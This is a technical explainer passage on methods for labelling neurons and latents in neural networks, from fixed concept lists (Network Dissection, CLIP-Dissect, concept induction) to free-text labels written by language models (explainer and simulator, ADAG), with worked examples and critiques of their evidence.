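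Because k, the number of units selected, keeps changing, the scores have to rank the units in an order that works for both small and large selections, with each selection contained in the next larger one. Units that can substitute for each other get their scores while others are partly missing, which never happens when units are ablated one at a time.

The researchers compared the method with others on eight tasks in grammar and arithmetic for Llama-3.1-8B. They treated the same neuron or latent at different words as separate units, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced the rest. One measure, CPR, averages how much of the model's original preference for the right answer remains, over selections of different sizes. Compactness is based on how often the right answer still wins, and gives small selections more weight. These are averages over the eight tasks:

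| Units and measure | Integrated gradients | Learned scores | Learned scores, small selections favoured in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, CPR | 1.47 | 6.22 | 3.90 |
| Neurons, compactness | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Latents, CPR | 1.20 | 5.83 | 3.73 |
| Latents, compactness | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

The method's lead on CPR is huge, but a value of 1 already means that the selected neurons keep the model's whole preference for the right answer on average. A value of 6 means that they favour the right answer much more strongly than the complete model does, largely because the selection leaves out units that work against it. Such a selection is useful for finding which neurons help and which hinder, but it doesn't faithfully reproduce the model's behaviour. CPR is also close to what the method trains for. On compactness, which can't exceed 1, integrated gradients did as well or better unless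 training favoured small selections, and even then the method's lead was tiny.

The learned scores also depend on the training settings. Earlier research had identified neurons in layer 18 that matter for some of the arithmetic tasks. The method ranked these neurons very high with one setting of the optimiser (the program that adjusts the scores), but with a more common setting it found them no more often than chance, even though its CPR scores were well above those of integrated gradients.

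The replacement value still matters. When Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with zeros in place of the partner's activations, the learned scores still did well, but the previously strong gradient methods did much worse. A ranking of neurons by contribution therefore needs to include the replacement value used. Learned scores describe a whole task rather than a particular input, so they are better for choosing which neurons to label than for explaining one answer.

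## Assigning each neuron a topic or concept from a fixed list

Labelling neurons by eye, as Zintgraf and colleagues did, requires a person to inspect every neuron, and another person might choose different labels. The obvious way to automate the job is to fix a list of possible labels in advance and have a program pick one for each neuron. These methods differ mainly in where the list comes from and what evidence they use to pick a label.

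### Topics from video captions

*Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) takes its list from sentences that people had written about videos. The team's network writes captions for short YouTube clips. An encoder turns 28 frames of a clip into activations, and a decoder turns those into a sentence, one word at a time. The team labelled the encoder's neurons. Each one combines information from earlier and later frames, so it can respond to an action such as dancing, which a single frame may not show. The team therefore did not label neurons by finding the image patches that activate them most.

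The dataset has 1,970 clips with about 40 captions each. The researchers joined each clip's captions into one document and ran a topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, on the documents. The model treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words, and it adjusts both to make the words in the documents likely. Words that often appear in the same documents end up with high probability in the same topic.

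The team set the number of topics to 100 and named each one from its most probable words. "Dog, tail, barking, wagging, small" is easy to name, and so is "eating, food, eats, eat, ate", in which the model grouped several forms of a word without help. "Walking, walks, race, turtle, walk" is harder to name, because the label "walk" leaves out "turtle".

Each clip now has a list **s** of 100 zeros and ones, showing which topics occur in its captions. The researchers used this list while training the network, by adding a second term to the loss (the quantity that training reduces):

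$$L=-\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})+\lambda\,\lVert f(\bar{\mathbf{v}})-\mathbf{s}\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network gives a low probability to the human caption **y** of the clip **x**. The second is large when f, a small two-layer network, predicts the wrong topics from **v̄**, the encoder's activations averaged over the frames. The constant λ, which the team set to 0.1, balances the two.

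The two layers of f were a compromise between readable neurons and good captions. A very powerful f could recover the topics however they were mixed across neurons, so training would do little to make single neurons readable. If f just copied its input, the neurons themselves would have to represent the topics, and the captions would probably get worse.

### Prediction difference maximisation

After training, the researchers assigned topics to neurons by ablation, with the topic predictor's score as the output. For a clip that contains topic i, they set each neuron j to zero in turn and picked the one whose removal lowered the topic's score the most:

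$$j_i^*=\arg\max_j\left([f(\bar{\mathbf{v}})]_i-[f(\bar{\mathbf{v}}_{\setminus j})]_i\right)$$

They called this prediction difference maximisation and repeated it for every topic in every training clip. If a neuron was assigned different topics in different clips, they kept only one "for simplicity" and did not say how they chose it.

Here is an invented example with three neurons and two topics. To keep the arithmetic short, the predictor is linear:

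dog = 0.6 × N1 + 0.3 × N2

grass = 0.5 × N1 + 0.1 × N2 + 0.4 × N3

Zeroing a neuron then lowers a score by the neuron's activation times its weight. Each cell gives the numbers for N1, N2 and N3.

| Clip | Activations | Fall in "dog" | Fall in "grass" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog playing in a yard | 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60, 0.15, 0 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.20 | N1 for both |
| Dog asleep on a sofa | 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.48, 0.18, 0 | not in the captions | N1 for "dog" |
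| Dogs racing across a field | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.54, 0.06, 0 | 0.45, 0.02, 0.28 | N1 for both |
| Football match | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | not in the captions | 0.05, 0.01, 0.36 | N3 for "grass" |

N1 receives the topic "dog" three times and "grass" twice. If the most frequent topic becomes the label, N1 is labeled "dog", and the final list of labels doesn't show its part in predicting grass. N2 gets no label, although it supplies more than a quarter of the dog score for the clip with the sofa.

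The missing topic causes problems when someone uses the label. Dong and colleagues let a person correct a bad caption by supplying a topic the caption left out. The program looks up the neurons assigned to that topic and increases each one's activation by its average in the training clips that contain the topic. In the example, N1 averages 0.9 in the three dog clips. Adding 0.9 raises "dog" by 0.54 and "grass" by 0.45, so the new caption may mention grass as well as a dog.

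The formula also always matches a topic to a neuron, even when no neuron matters much more than the others. If removing any one of 500 neurons lowered a topic's score by about 0.002, the formula would still pick the neuron whose removal lowered it very slightly more than the rest.

### What the 2017 results support

The researchers compared their network with one trained without the topic term. The first two rows score captions by their similarity to human ones.

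| Measure | Without topics | With topics |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.416 | 0.446 |
| METEOR | 0.295 | 0.297 |
| Accuracy at recognising actions | 88.50% | 91.13% |

For the last row, they froze the trained encoders and used them to sort clips into 11 actions, such as diving and horse riding. The test had 800 clips, so the gain is 21 clips. An encoder trained only on the action task scored 90.13%.

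They also tried the correction procedure on 20 test clips with inaccurate captions. They cut each clip in two, supplied the missing topic for the first half, and trained the encoder to produce the corrected activations by itself. The captions for the second half improved in 17 of the 20 clips. The model's scores on the whole test set stayed about the same after the corrections (0.449 and 0.298).

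These results addressed a common worry at the time, that a network must lose performance to become more interpretable. But they are weak evidence that the labels are correct. The topic term gives the encoder extra information about what people say in captions, which could improve its captions even if every neuron had the wrong label. The correction test is stronger evidence because it acts on the labelled neurons. However, the second half of a clip usually shows much the same thing as the first, and the researchers did not check whether raising the activations of other neurons would have worked too.

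Nobody scored the labels themselves, for example by measuring how often the "dog" neuron is active in new clips with and without dogs. The published plots show a few neurons in a few clips. They look convincing but are too few to estimate an error rate.

The procedure also has gaps. The researchers replaced activations only with zero, which is the middle of the range for this kind of encoder, whose activations run from −1 to 1. More seriously, they measured each neuron's effect on f but not on the captions. The decoder is a separate part of the network, and a neuron with a large effect on f may have no effect on the decoder's output. Measuring how far the probability of "dog" falls in the caption would have been a more direct test.

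Unlike most networks, this one was trained to make topics readable from its neurons. An ordinary network also has no f, so a researcher would have to train one afterwards. Dong and colleagues averaged the activations over clips that share a topic and found sharp peaks at a few neurons in their own network, but a much less clear pattern in the one trained without topics. The method would probably work less well on an ordinary network. The same group soon found that neuron labels can also fail on images altered to fool a network.

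### Highest average activation

If each input already has a topic, a simpler method is to average the neuron's activation over each topic's inputs and label the neuron with the topic that has the highest average. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) did this in *Beyond Accuracy* for classifiers that detect suicide risk in Reddit posts. Their units were 4,096 latents from a small language model, and their topics were risk factors such as anxiety, bullying and financial crisis. A latent's activation for a post was its highest activation on any word piece in that post.

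This method labels a unit by what activates it, whereas Dong's team used what the unit contributes. It needs no ablation, and a constant resting level doesn't affect the label because it adds the same amount to every topic's average. But even a latent that responds to full stops would be assigned whichever topic had the highest average. A latent with averages of 0.51 for anxiety, 0.50 for family issues and 0.49 for bullying would be labelled an anxiety latent. Ghanadian and colleagues call the mapping descriptive rather than exclusive, and they did not test whether the latents influence the classifier's decisions.

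They used the labels to compare two classifiers, one trained only on real posts and one also trained on synthetic posts covering neglected topics. The second had more latents for immigration, perfectionism and family issues, and it separated posts on most topics better from ordinary Reddit posts. The distance between the average activations for immigration posts and ordinary posts was 0.015 in the first classifier and 0.199 in the second, where 0 means the averages point in the same direction. The topic posts in this test were synthetic and the ordinary posts were real, so part of the increase may come from the second classifier having learned what synthetic posts look like.

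### Overlap with labelled regions

Images provide more detailed evidence because researchers can see where in the image a channel is active. If a channel detects lamps, it should be active where the lamps are.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built a method on this idea. They merged several datasets in which people had outlined and named the contents of pictures, and added colour names for every pixel. The combined dataset, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

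1. Run the network on every picture and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its picture, and mark the regions above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled with the concept by the area that is either. (This is intersection over union.)
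5. Give the channel the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds because the marked area is only about 0.5% of all pixels. Even a perfect detector can mark only a small part of a common concept. If the concept covers 10% of the pixels, the best possible score is 0.5 / 10 = 0.05, and a concept that covers more than 12.5% can hardly pass. The examples on Bau and colleagues' project page include a dog channel with a score of 0.216 and a train channel with 0.293.

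The researchers asked people to judge the labels for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. They used only channels that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden evidently had too few colours and textures to describe what early layers respond to. Sometimes the two kinds of label disagreed without either being plainly wrong. For one channel, the human label was "horizontal lines" and the automatic one was "crosswalk".

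Bau and colleagues used the same scores to answer an older question, whether single neurons deserve labels at all or whether any random mixture of neurons would look just as meaningful. They replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures that keep all the information (a rotation, in mathematical terms), and the number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. So the individual channels in that layer were more meaningful than random mixtures, though the test could only count concepts on the fixed list.

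The method's main drawback is that it needs pictures in which people have outlined the objects. A 2020 version instead uses a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects automatically, but that model can only outline objects from its own fixed list.

### Similarity between pictures and words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) does not need the outlines. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same for text, and training makes the two lists similar when the text fits the picture. CLIP can therefore compare any word with any picture, so the list of labels can be a plain text file. *CLIP-Dissect* used the 20,000 most common English words.

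The program computes the similarity of every picture to every word, records the neuron's activation on every picture, and looks for the word whose similarities best match the activations. The result depends heavily on what "best match" means. A simple correlation-like measure, cosine similarity, gave poor labels, probably because it pays too much attention to the many pictures on which the neuron is barely active. A better measure looks at the set B of pictures that activate the neuron most:

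$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_{x\in B}\log p(t\mid x)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

Here p(t|x) is the probability CLIP assigns to the word t for picture x, and p(t) is how well t fits, on average, the pictures that most activate the layer's neurons. The second term penalises words that would suit any neuron.

Suppose B has two pictures, and λ is 1. CLIP gives "grass" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and "zebra" 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.20 and 0.06, so "grass" fits the pictures better. But if the average products over all neurons are 0.10 for "grass" and 0.01 for "zebra", the scores are log 2 and log 6, and "zebra" wins. (The final version of the method uses the top 100 pictures and lets the less activating ones count for less.)

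The neurons in a classifier's last layer provide a good test because each stands for a known category. Given the 1,000 category names as its list, the method picked exactly the right name for 95% of the last-layer neurons of ResNet-50, compared with 16% for cosine similarity. On another network, with Broden's concepts as the list, it was right for 58% of neurons, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. The method labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes, while Network Dissection took more than 4 hours.

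The method can identify a neuron's concept even when none of the pictures show it. Using a set of small pictures with no dogs or birds, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It presumably relied on partial resemblances, which a method based on outlines can't use.

Hidden neurons have no known correct label, so people had to judge the labels. For 500 neurons, two evaluators judged whether the label matched the ten pictures that activated the neuron most, with "maybe" counting as half. The average score was 65.5%, and the evaluators agreed on 68.4% of the neurons. In a larger test with paid raters, the labels averaged 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words, so a rating near the middle of the scale is little evidence that a label fits.

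The typical mistake is to label a neuron with something that usually accompanies a pattern instead of the pattern itself. Oikarinen and Weng report an early neuron labeled "zebra" that probably detects stripes, and another labeled "underwater" that probably detects blue. A third is active on white backgrounds, which their method failed to detect. Because the method averages a channel over its positions, it can't identify which part of the image caused the activation.

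### Subtracting lookalikes

Things that occur together cause the same problem in later layers. If most pictures with a spider's web also show a spider, the pictures that most activate a web neuron will seem to support the label "spider".

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, add pictures that look similar but leave the neuron comparatively inactive. For each of the 30 pictures that activate the neuron most, they find the picture that CLIP considers most similar among those with below-average activation. They then remove from the first picture's CLIP vector what it shares with the second's:

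$$\mathbf{v}=\phi(x^+)-\gamma\,\langle\phi(x^+),\phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

φ(x⁺) is the vector of the activating picture and φ(x⁻) that of its lookalike, both of length 1. The angle brackets multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results, which gives their similarity. γ sets how much to remove. The program adds up the results for all 30 pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label whose vector matches the sum best.

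In a toy example, each picture is represented by two numbers, the first for "web" and the second for "spider". A picture of a spider in its web is (0.6, 0.8), and a picture of a spider on a leaf is (0, 1). Without subtraction, "spider" scores higher for the first picture, by 0.8 to 0.6. The similarity of the two pictures is 0.8, so subtraction with γ = 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), and "web" scores higher. With γ = 0.5 the result is (0.6, 0.4), and "web" is still higher. In a similar case with a real latent, other methods gave the label "spider" or "garden spider", while the subtraction method gave "spider web". One of the pictures that most activates this latent shows a web with no spider.

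To compare methods, they generated pictures from each label and measured the unit's average activation on them, as a percentage of its highest activation on real pictures. Each method labeled 200 units of each kind, using the same list of category names. They had extended SemanticLens, which has no subtraction. Linear Explanations fits the neuron's whole range of activations.

| Units | SemanticLens | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | Contrastive, γ = 1 |
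|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 channels | 28.2 | 31.0 | 31.1 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-101 channels | 35.3 | 34.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Latents, first type | 50.4 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 57.2 |
| Latents, second type | 29.0 | 29.2 | 33.4 | 34.7 |

The gains are consistent but modest. Bouanani and colleagues report average relative improvements of 14% over SemanticLens, 11% over Linear Explanations and 6% over CLIP-Dissect across these tests and similar ones with larger lists. However, labels from Linear Explanations best predicted activations across ordinary pictures, with a correlation of 0.276 against 0.242.

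Subtraction can also remove information needed to find the right label. For a latent that detects elephants, the lookalikes were other animals in similar landscapes. Subtracting them removed most of the animal-related information, and the method assigned the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, it assigned "African elephant".

The problem was worse with pictures of skin lesions, which all have similar CLIP embeddings. The average similarity between activating pictures and their lookalikes was 0.96, and at that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector only 0.28 times as long as the original. When the list consisted of the dataset's eight diagnoses, the method's labels had a correlation of 0.12 with activations, compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect's labels.

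### Concepts from background knowledge

Lookalikes show what a neuron does not respond to. A method from logic uses such negative evidence differently, by searching for a description that is true of the pictures that activate the neuron and false of the rest.

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach, called concept induction, to 64 neurons near the end of a network that recognises ten kinds of scene. The list was a hierarchy of about 2 million classes drawn from Wikipedia. People had already listed the objects in each picture, and the researchers matched the objects' names to the classes.

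One neuron, for instance, had a maximum activation of 10.90. Pictures that activated it to at least 80% of this (8.72) were positive examples, and pictures at or below 20% (2.18) were negative ones. The program measures a description's quality by its coverage, the share of all examples it sorts correctly. For this neuron it proposed "cross_walk", which had a coverage of 0.994.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because with 5 positive examples and 995 negative ones, a description that is true of no picture has a coverage of 0.995. The researchers therefore treated the labels as hypotheses and tested them on new pictures, which they found by searching Google Images for each label. The label "dishcloth, toaster" had a coverage of 0.999, but only 16% of the new pictures for it activated its neuron, compared with 39% of the pictures for other labels.

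For "cross_walk", 165 of 186 new pictures (89%) activated the neuron, compared with 29% of the pictures for other labels. The researchers considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron, and 20 of the 64 neurons met this threshold. They then tested these 20 on further pictures with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the activations and checks whether those for the label's own pictures rank higher than chance would explain. Nineteen of the 20 passed.

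It is not quite clear what counted as activating a neuron. The 2023 paper requires 80% of the maximum and reports that 43 of the last 47 crosswalk pictures met this threshold. Their average activation would then have to be at least 8.0, but the same table gives 4.17. The numbers make sense if any activation above zero was enough, which is a much easier test.

A label can also pass the test without being specific. The neuron labelled "central_reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway) was active for 96% of the pictures of central reservations and 85% of the others. The difference is statistically significant, but someone who sees the neuron active learns almost nothing about whether the picture shows a central reservation.

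Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied the same confirmation to labels from two other sources, CLIP-Dissect and the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 received the names of the objects in the positive and negative pictures.

| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Of these, passed the statistical test | Different confirmed labels |
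|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best. It produced the widest range of labels, but GPT-4 labelled more neurons, so the ranking depends on the measure. The researchers also argue that a method for explaining networks should not itself be a network that nobody can explain. Concept induction meets this standard, since anyone can check which pictures a description fits. But it needs a list of objects for every picture, and it can only find descriptions built from those objects.

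In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) adapted the procedure to a network that sorts news reports into world, sports, business and technology. They took the words most typical of the reports that activate a neuron, dropped those also common in the reports that don't, and looked up the rest in WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. GPT-4 wrote the test sentences. Of 53 neurons, 31 had their labels confirmed on the first half of the sentences, 25 of these were confirmed again on the second half, and 23 passed the statistical test.

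Seven of those 25 neurons have labels made up of the same three concepts (Iraq, Gaza Strip and Baghdad) in varying order. Given the task, these neurons may instead respond to world news in general, and the dataset may happen to contain a lot about the Middle East. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the sentences meant to leave a neuron inactive only had to avoid the label's concepts. Sentences about world news from elsewhere, such as an election in Brazil, would have been more informative.

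### What a fixed list cannot express

The simplest limit of a fixed list is that it may lack the concept a neuron responds to. Bau and colleagues state that a neuron for something absent from Broden will score badly, however clear its meaning is to a person. Other methods give such a neuron the nearest available label, which is worse for the reader because the label looks like any other. Topics drawn from video captions are likely to miss lighting and camera movement, because people describing a video mention dogs and dancing but rarely these.

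Some neurons fit nothing on the list, so Oikarinen and Weng suggest leaving a neuron unlabelled if its best score is below 0.16. They chose this cut-off so that their evaluators would give the remaining labels an average score of 75%. By this standard, 78% of the neurons they examined in ResNet-50 have a usable label.

A longer list is a partial remedy. When Oikarinen and Weng lengthened theirs from 3,000 words to 20,000, the similarity between their labels and the true names of last-layer neurons rose from 0.42 to 0.53. When they used the actual category names as the list, it was 0.97. But a longer list also contains more labels that can be chosen by accident, as "elephant tree" was.

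No list of single concepts can describe a combination, such as "a dog on grass" or "a car, unless it is red". Adding combinations to the list soon becomes impractical, because Broden's 1,197 concepts form about 716,000 pairs and 285 million triples, before counting "or" and "not". Oikarinen and Weng tried pairs of words, but to save computation they considered only the 100 best single words for each neuron, so they would miss a pair whose words both fit poorly on their own. Concept induction can join concepts with "and", as in "mountain, bushes", though many of its pairs look arbitrary, such as the confirmed label "footboard, chain".

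Polysemantic neurons are a separate difficulty, because describing one correctly takes several entries from the list. Dong's team and Bau's team both noticed that a neuron could match more than one concept, but they kept only one. This reporting choice is easy to change. A program could print the three best topics with their scores, so readers could see whether the first was far ahead. A neuron that means different things at different activation strengths is harder to label, for instance one that is weakly active for any animal and strongly active for cats.

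Lists of things seen in pictures or mentioned in posts also describe only inputs, so none would have a suitable entry for the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an".

Fixed lists are useful for comparing networks. Everyone who runs Network Dissection on the same network gets the same labels, and the number of concepts detected by two networks can be compared only if both use the same list. For describing a single neuron, the evidence favours a more flexible list. Bouanani and colleagues repeated their comparison after adding short phrases to the list. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) had written these phrases about each unit's own pictures and similar ones. For ResNet-50, their method assigned one of the new phrases to 95 of the 200 channels, and the average activation on pictures generated from the labels rose from 34.4% to 41.2%.

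## Writing labels in free text with a language model

EleutherAI, an open research group, gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". A fixed list of concepts is unlikely to have an entry for that, but a person could describe it in one sentence after reading a few passages. Since 2023, researchers have had language models read the passages and write the sentence.

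### The explainer and the simulator

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. As the explainer, GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron from examples of the neuron's activity. As the simulator, it then predicted the neuron's activations on a piece of text, given only the text and the label. If the predictions are good, the label presumably contains most of what matters about the neuron's activity.

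A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has a separate activation at each token. In the form that most later work follows, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text, and keep the passages in which the neuron's activation rises highest.
2. Mark the tokens at which the neuron is active.
3. Give the marked passages to the explainer and ask for a short description. Repeat this to get several candidate labels.
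4. Give the simulator one candidate at a time, with new, unmarked passages, and have it predict an activation from 0 to 10 for every token.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, and keep the candidate with the highest.

In step 4, the simulator's prediction is an average weighted by probability. If the simulator assigns a probability of 60% to 10 and 40% to 5, the prediction is 8.

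Suppose a neuron has these activations on the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st", and the explainer has proposed two labels:

| | Submissions | are | due | September | 1st | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 | |
| Predicted from "deadlines" | 4 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Predicted from "dates" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.29 |

"Deadlines" wins, mainly because "dates" gives the simulator no reason to expect anything at "due".

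OpenAI, where the team worked, published labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, with an average of 0.151 according to Choi and colleagues. GPT-4's labels were worse than labels written by people, and the method worked less well on larger models. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples to its own label and revised the label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the labels with the most confident scores.

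### More candidates and cheaper models

Choi and colleagues used the same procedure, with several changes, to produce the labels they released for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the explainer intact text with brackets around the most active tokens, whereas Bills and colleagues had given it a list of tokens with a number beside each. The bracketed text is easier to read and led to better labels. They also had the explainer write 25 candidate labels for each neuron, using a different selection of 10 to 20 passages each time to make the candidates more varied.

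One neuron in the model's last layer shows why this helps. Its passages included a legal notice in capitals, a software bug report, a Russian text about datasets and an Italian one about black holes. Five of the candidates were:

| Candidate label (some shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
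| Technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

A single attempt would probably have given this neuron a useless label. But the gains shrink as the number of candidates grows. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because the candidates became more alike.

Scoring 25 candidates for every neuron with a large simulator would have taken too much compute, so the team trained a small one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It learned to predict activations first from randomly chosen candidates, then from the candidates that scored best in the first round. The team also trained the explainer on the best labels. Fifty candidates from the trained explainer were as good as 150 from the original.

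Neurons in Llama, unlike ReLU neurons, can have negative activations, so each one got two labels, one for positive activations and one for negative. The two labels are sometimes related. For example, one neuron has strongly negative activations on places on the US west coast, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and strongly positive activations on "east" and related words.

For comparison, one of the researchers wrote labels for 100 random neurons, spending about 3.6 minutes on each. The researcher could check a label's score and revise it, and tried about three labels per neuron. On new passages, the automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. When a larger model without special training did the simulating, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic labels still scored higher, but the drop means that most of the apparent progress since 2023, from 0.151 to 0.61, can't be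 credited to better labels. The simulator, the labelled model and the passages had also changed.

The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) made labels much cheaper to write by generating only one per latent. It gave the explainer, the freely available Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent, which would cost $200 per million latents. Testing the labels costs much more. With 100 test passages for each, simulation would cost about $36,000 per million latents, while asking a model which passages should activate the latent would cost about $6,000.

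Using a stronger model to write the labels no longer helped much. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than Llama at the time, scored about the same as Llama's, and both were similar to human labels. The choice of passages mattered more. Labels written from only the strongest activations were precise but missed weaker ones, while labels written from the whole range were sometimes too broad to mean anything. Labels for latents also scored significantly higher than labels for neurons.

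### Where a neuron is active, and what made it active

All of these methods mark the tokens at which the neuron is active. Earlier tokens often cause that activity, because attention carries information forward through the text.

Take the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should continue with "Austin". Suppose a neuron stays at 0 until the last word. By then the model has collected information from the earlier words, and the neuron computes 4 × capital + 5 × Dallas, where each word counts as 1 if it is present. Its activation is 9, and gradient times input divides this between the two words:

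| | The | capital | of | the | state | containing | Dallas | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at this word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Part of the 9 due to this word | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Given the first row, with brackets around "is", and a few more passages marked the same way, an explainer might write "the verb 'is' in statements of fact". Given the second row, with brackets around "capital" and "Dallas", it might write "the capital of the state Dallas is in". A capable explainer could infer the second label from the brackets around "is" alone, since it can read the whole sentence. That gets harder when sixty words come before the marked one and any of them could be the cause.

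The evidence used for scoring has to match as well. Suppose the simulator applies the second label literally and predicts 10 at "capital" and "Dallas" and 0 elsewhere. These predictions have a correlation of −0.22 with the first row and 0.99 with the second. The ordinary procedure scores against the first row, so it would throw away the more informative label.

For a neuron that detects a single word, the two rows are the same. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often they differ in a real model. They picked 128 random neurons from each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the 20 passages that activated each most strongly in either direction, and attributed the activations to the tokens before them. The preceding 8 tokens were enough to explain the activation well in the first three layers, but were increasingly insufficient in later layers.

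These figures exclude the start-of-text token. In later layers it gets most of the attribution, probably because attention often goes to it when no other token is relevant. A labelling method has to ignore this token, or it would be highlighted in every passage given to the explainer.

Marks for causes are also more expensive, since each neuron needs its own backward pass, and gradient times input has the faults described earlier.

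### ADAG: a label for each side

ADAG ("automatically describing attribution graphs") uses attributions to label neurons by what activates them and how they affect the output. An attribution graph shows which units mattered for a particular output and how they are linked. Before ADAG, programs could draw these graphs, but a person had to work out what each unit was doing.

The method starts with a set of similar prompts, such as questions about the capitals of American states. For each prompt, it computes activation times gradient for every MLP neuron, using the total score of the five most likely next tokens as the output. It keeps the neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of this total.

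Each remaining neuron then gets two profiles for every prompt:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Contrib}_j=m\cdot\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

Here m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i, and yⱼ is the score of possible next token j. The first profile is an input attribution and the second is a contribution, as defined earlier. If a neuron has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation raises the score of "Austin" by 1.5 and lowers the score of "Oklahoma" by 0.5, its contributions are +3 to "Austin" and −1 to "Oklahoma".

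The gradients come from a version of relevance propagation that holds attention fixed, so words that only direct attention elsewhere get no credit.

#### Grouping the neurons

A single prompt can involve hundreds of neurons, many of which do nearly the same thing, so ADAG groups them before labelling. For each prompt, it measures how similar two neurons' input profiles are and how similar their output profiles are, each on a scale from −1 to 1. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. It then averages these means over all the prompts in which both neurons matter, and a standard clustering program uses the averages to form the groups.

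The harmonic mean keeps neurons with opposite effects apart. Suppose two neurons both depend on "Dallas", but one tends to raise the words that the other lowers. Their input similarity is 0.9 and their output similarity is −0.3. The harmonic mean gives 0, while an ordinary average gives 0.3, which might put them in the same group. With 64 groups, hardly any pair of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs when the researchers joined the two profiles end to end and used standard clustering methods. The user still has to choose the number of groups.

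#### Writing and scoring the labels

For the input side, ADAG averages the profiles in a group, puts brackets around tokens with high attributions, and passes the text to Choi and colleagues' trained explainer and simulator. For the output side, the explainer receives each prompt with its possible next tokens, scored from −10 to 10. The simulator receives the label and the same tokens without the scores, and predicts the scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, is used here as both explainer and simulator. ADAG keeps the best candidate label for each side, and a larger model condenses the two labels into one to three words, such as "Dallas Texas". A group that suppresses something gets a label like "not[southern capitals]".

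Reusing the trained explainer and simulator is convenient, but they learned from activations rather than attributions. The explainer's instructions include a rule that a description must not depend on later words. This rule suits activations, which can't depend on later words, but it doesn't suit attributions. For example, "Dallas" gets its score because of a neuron that becomes active at a later word. This probably does little harm in the questions about capitals, since they all have the same form.

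Arora and colleagues compared the explainer's labels with an expert's on eight groups that earlier researchers had assembled by hand. The expert and the explainer saw the same examples, and the same simulators scored both sets of labels. Groups named "say …" promote a word or kind of word.

| Group | Inputs: model | Inputs: expert | Outputs: model | Outputs: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
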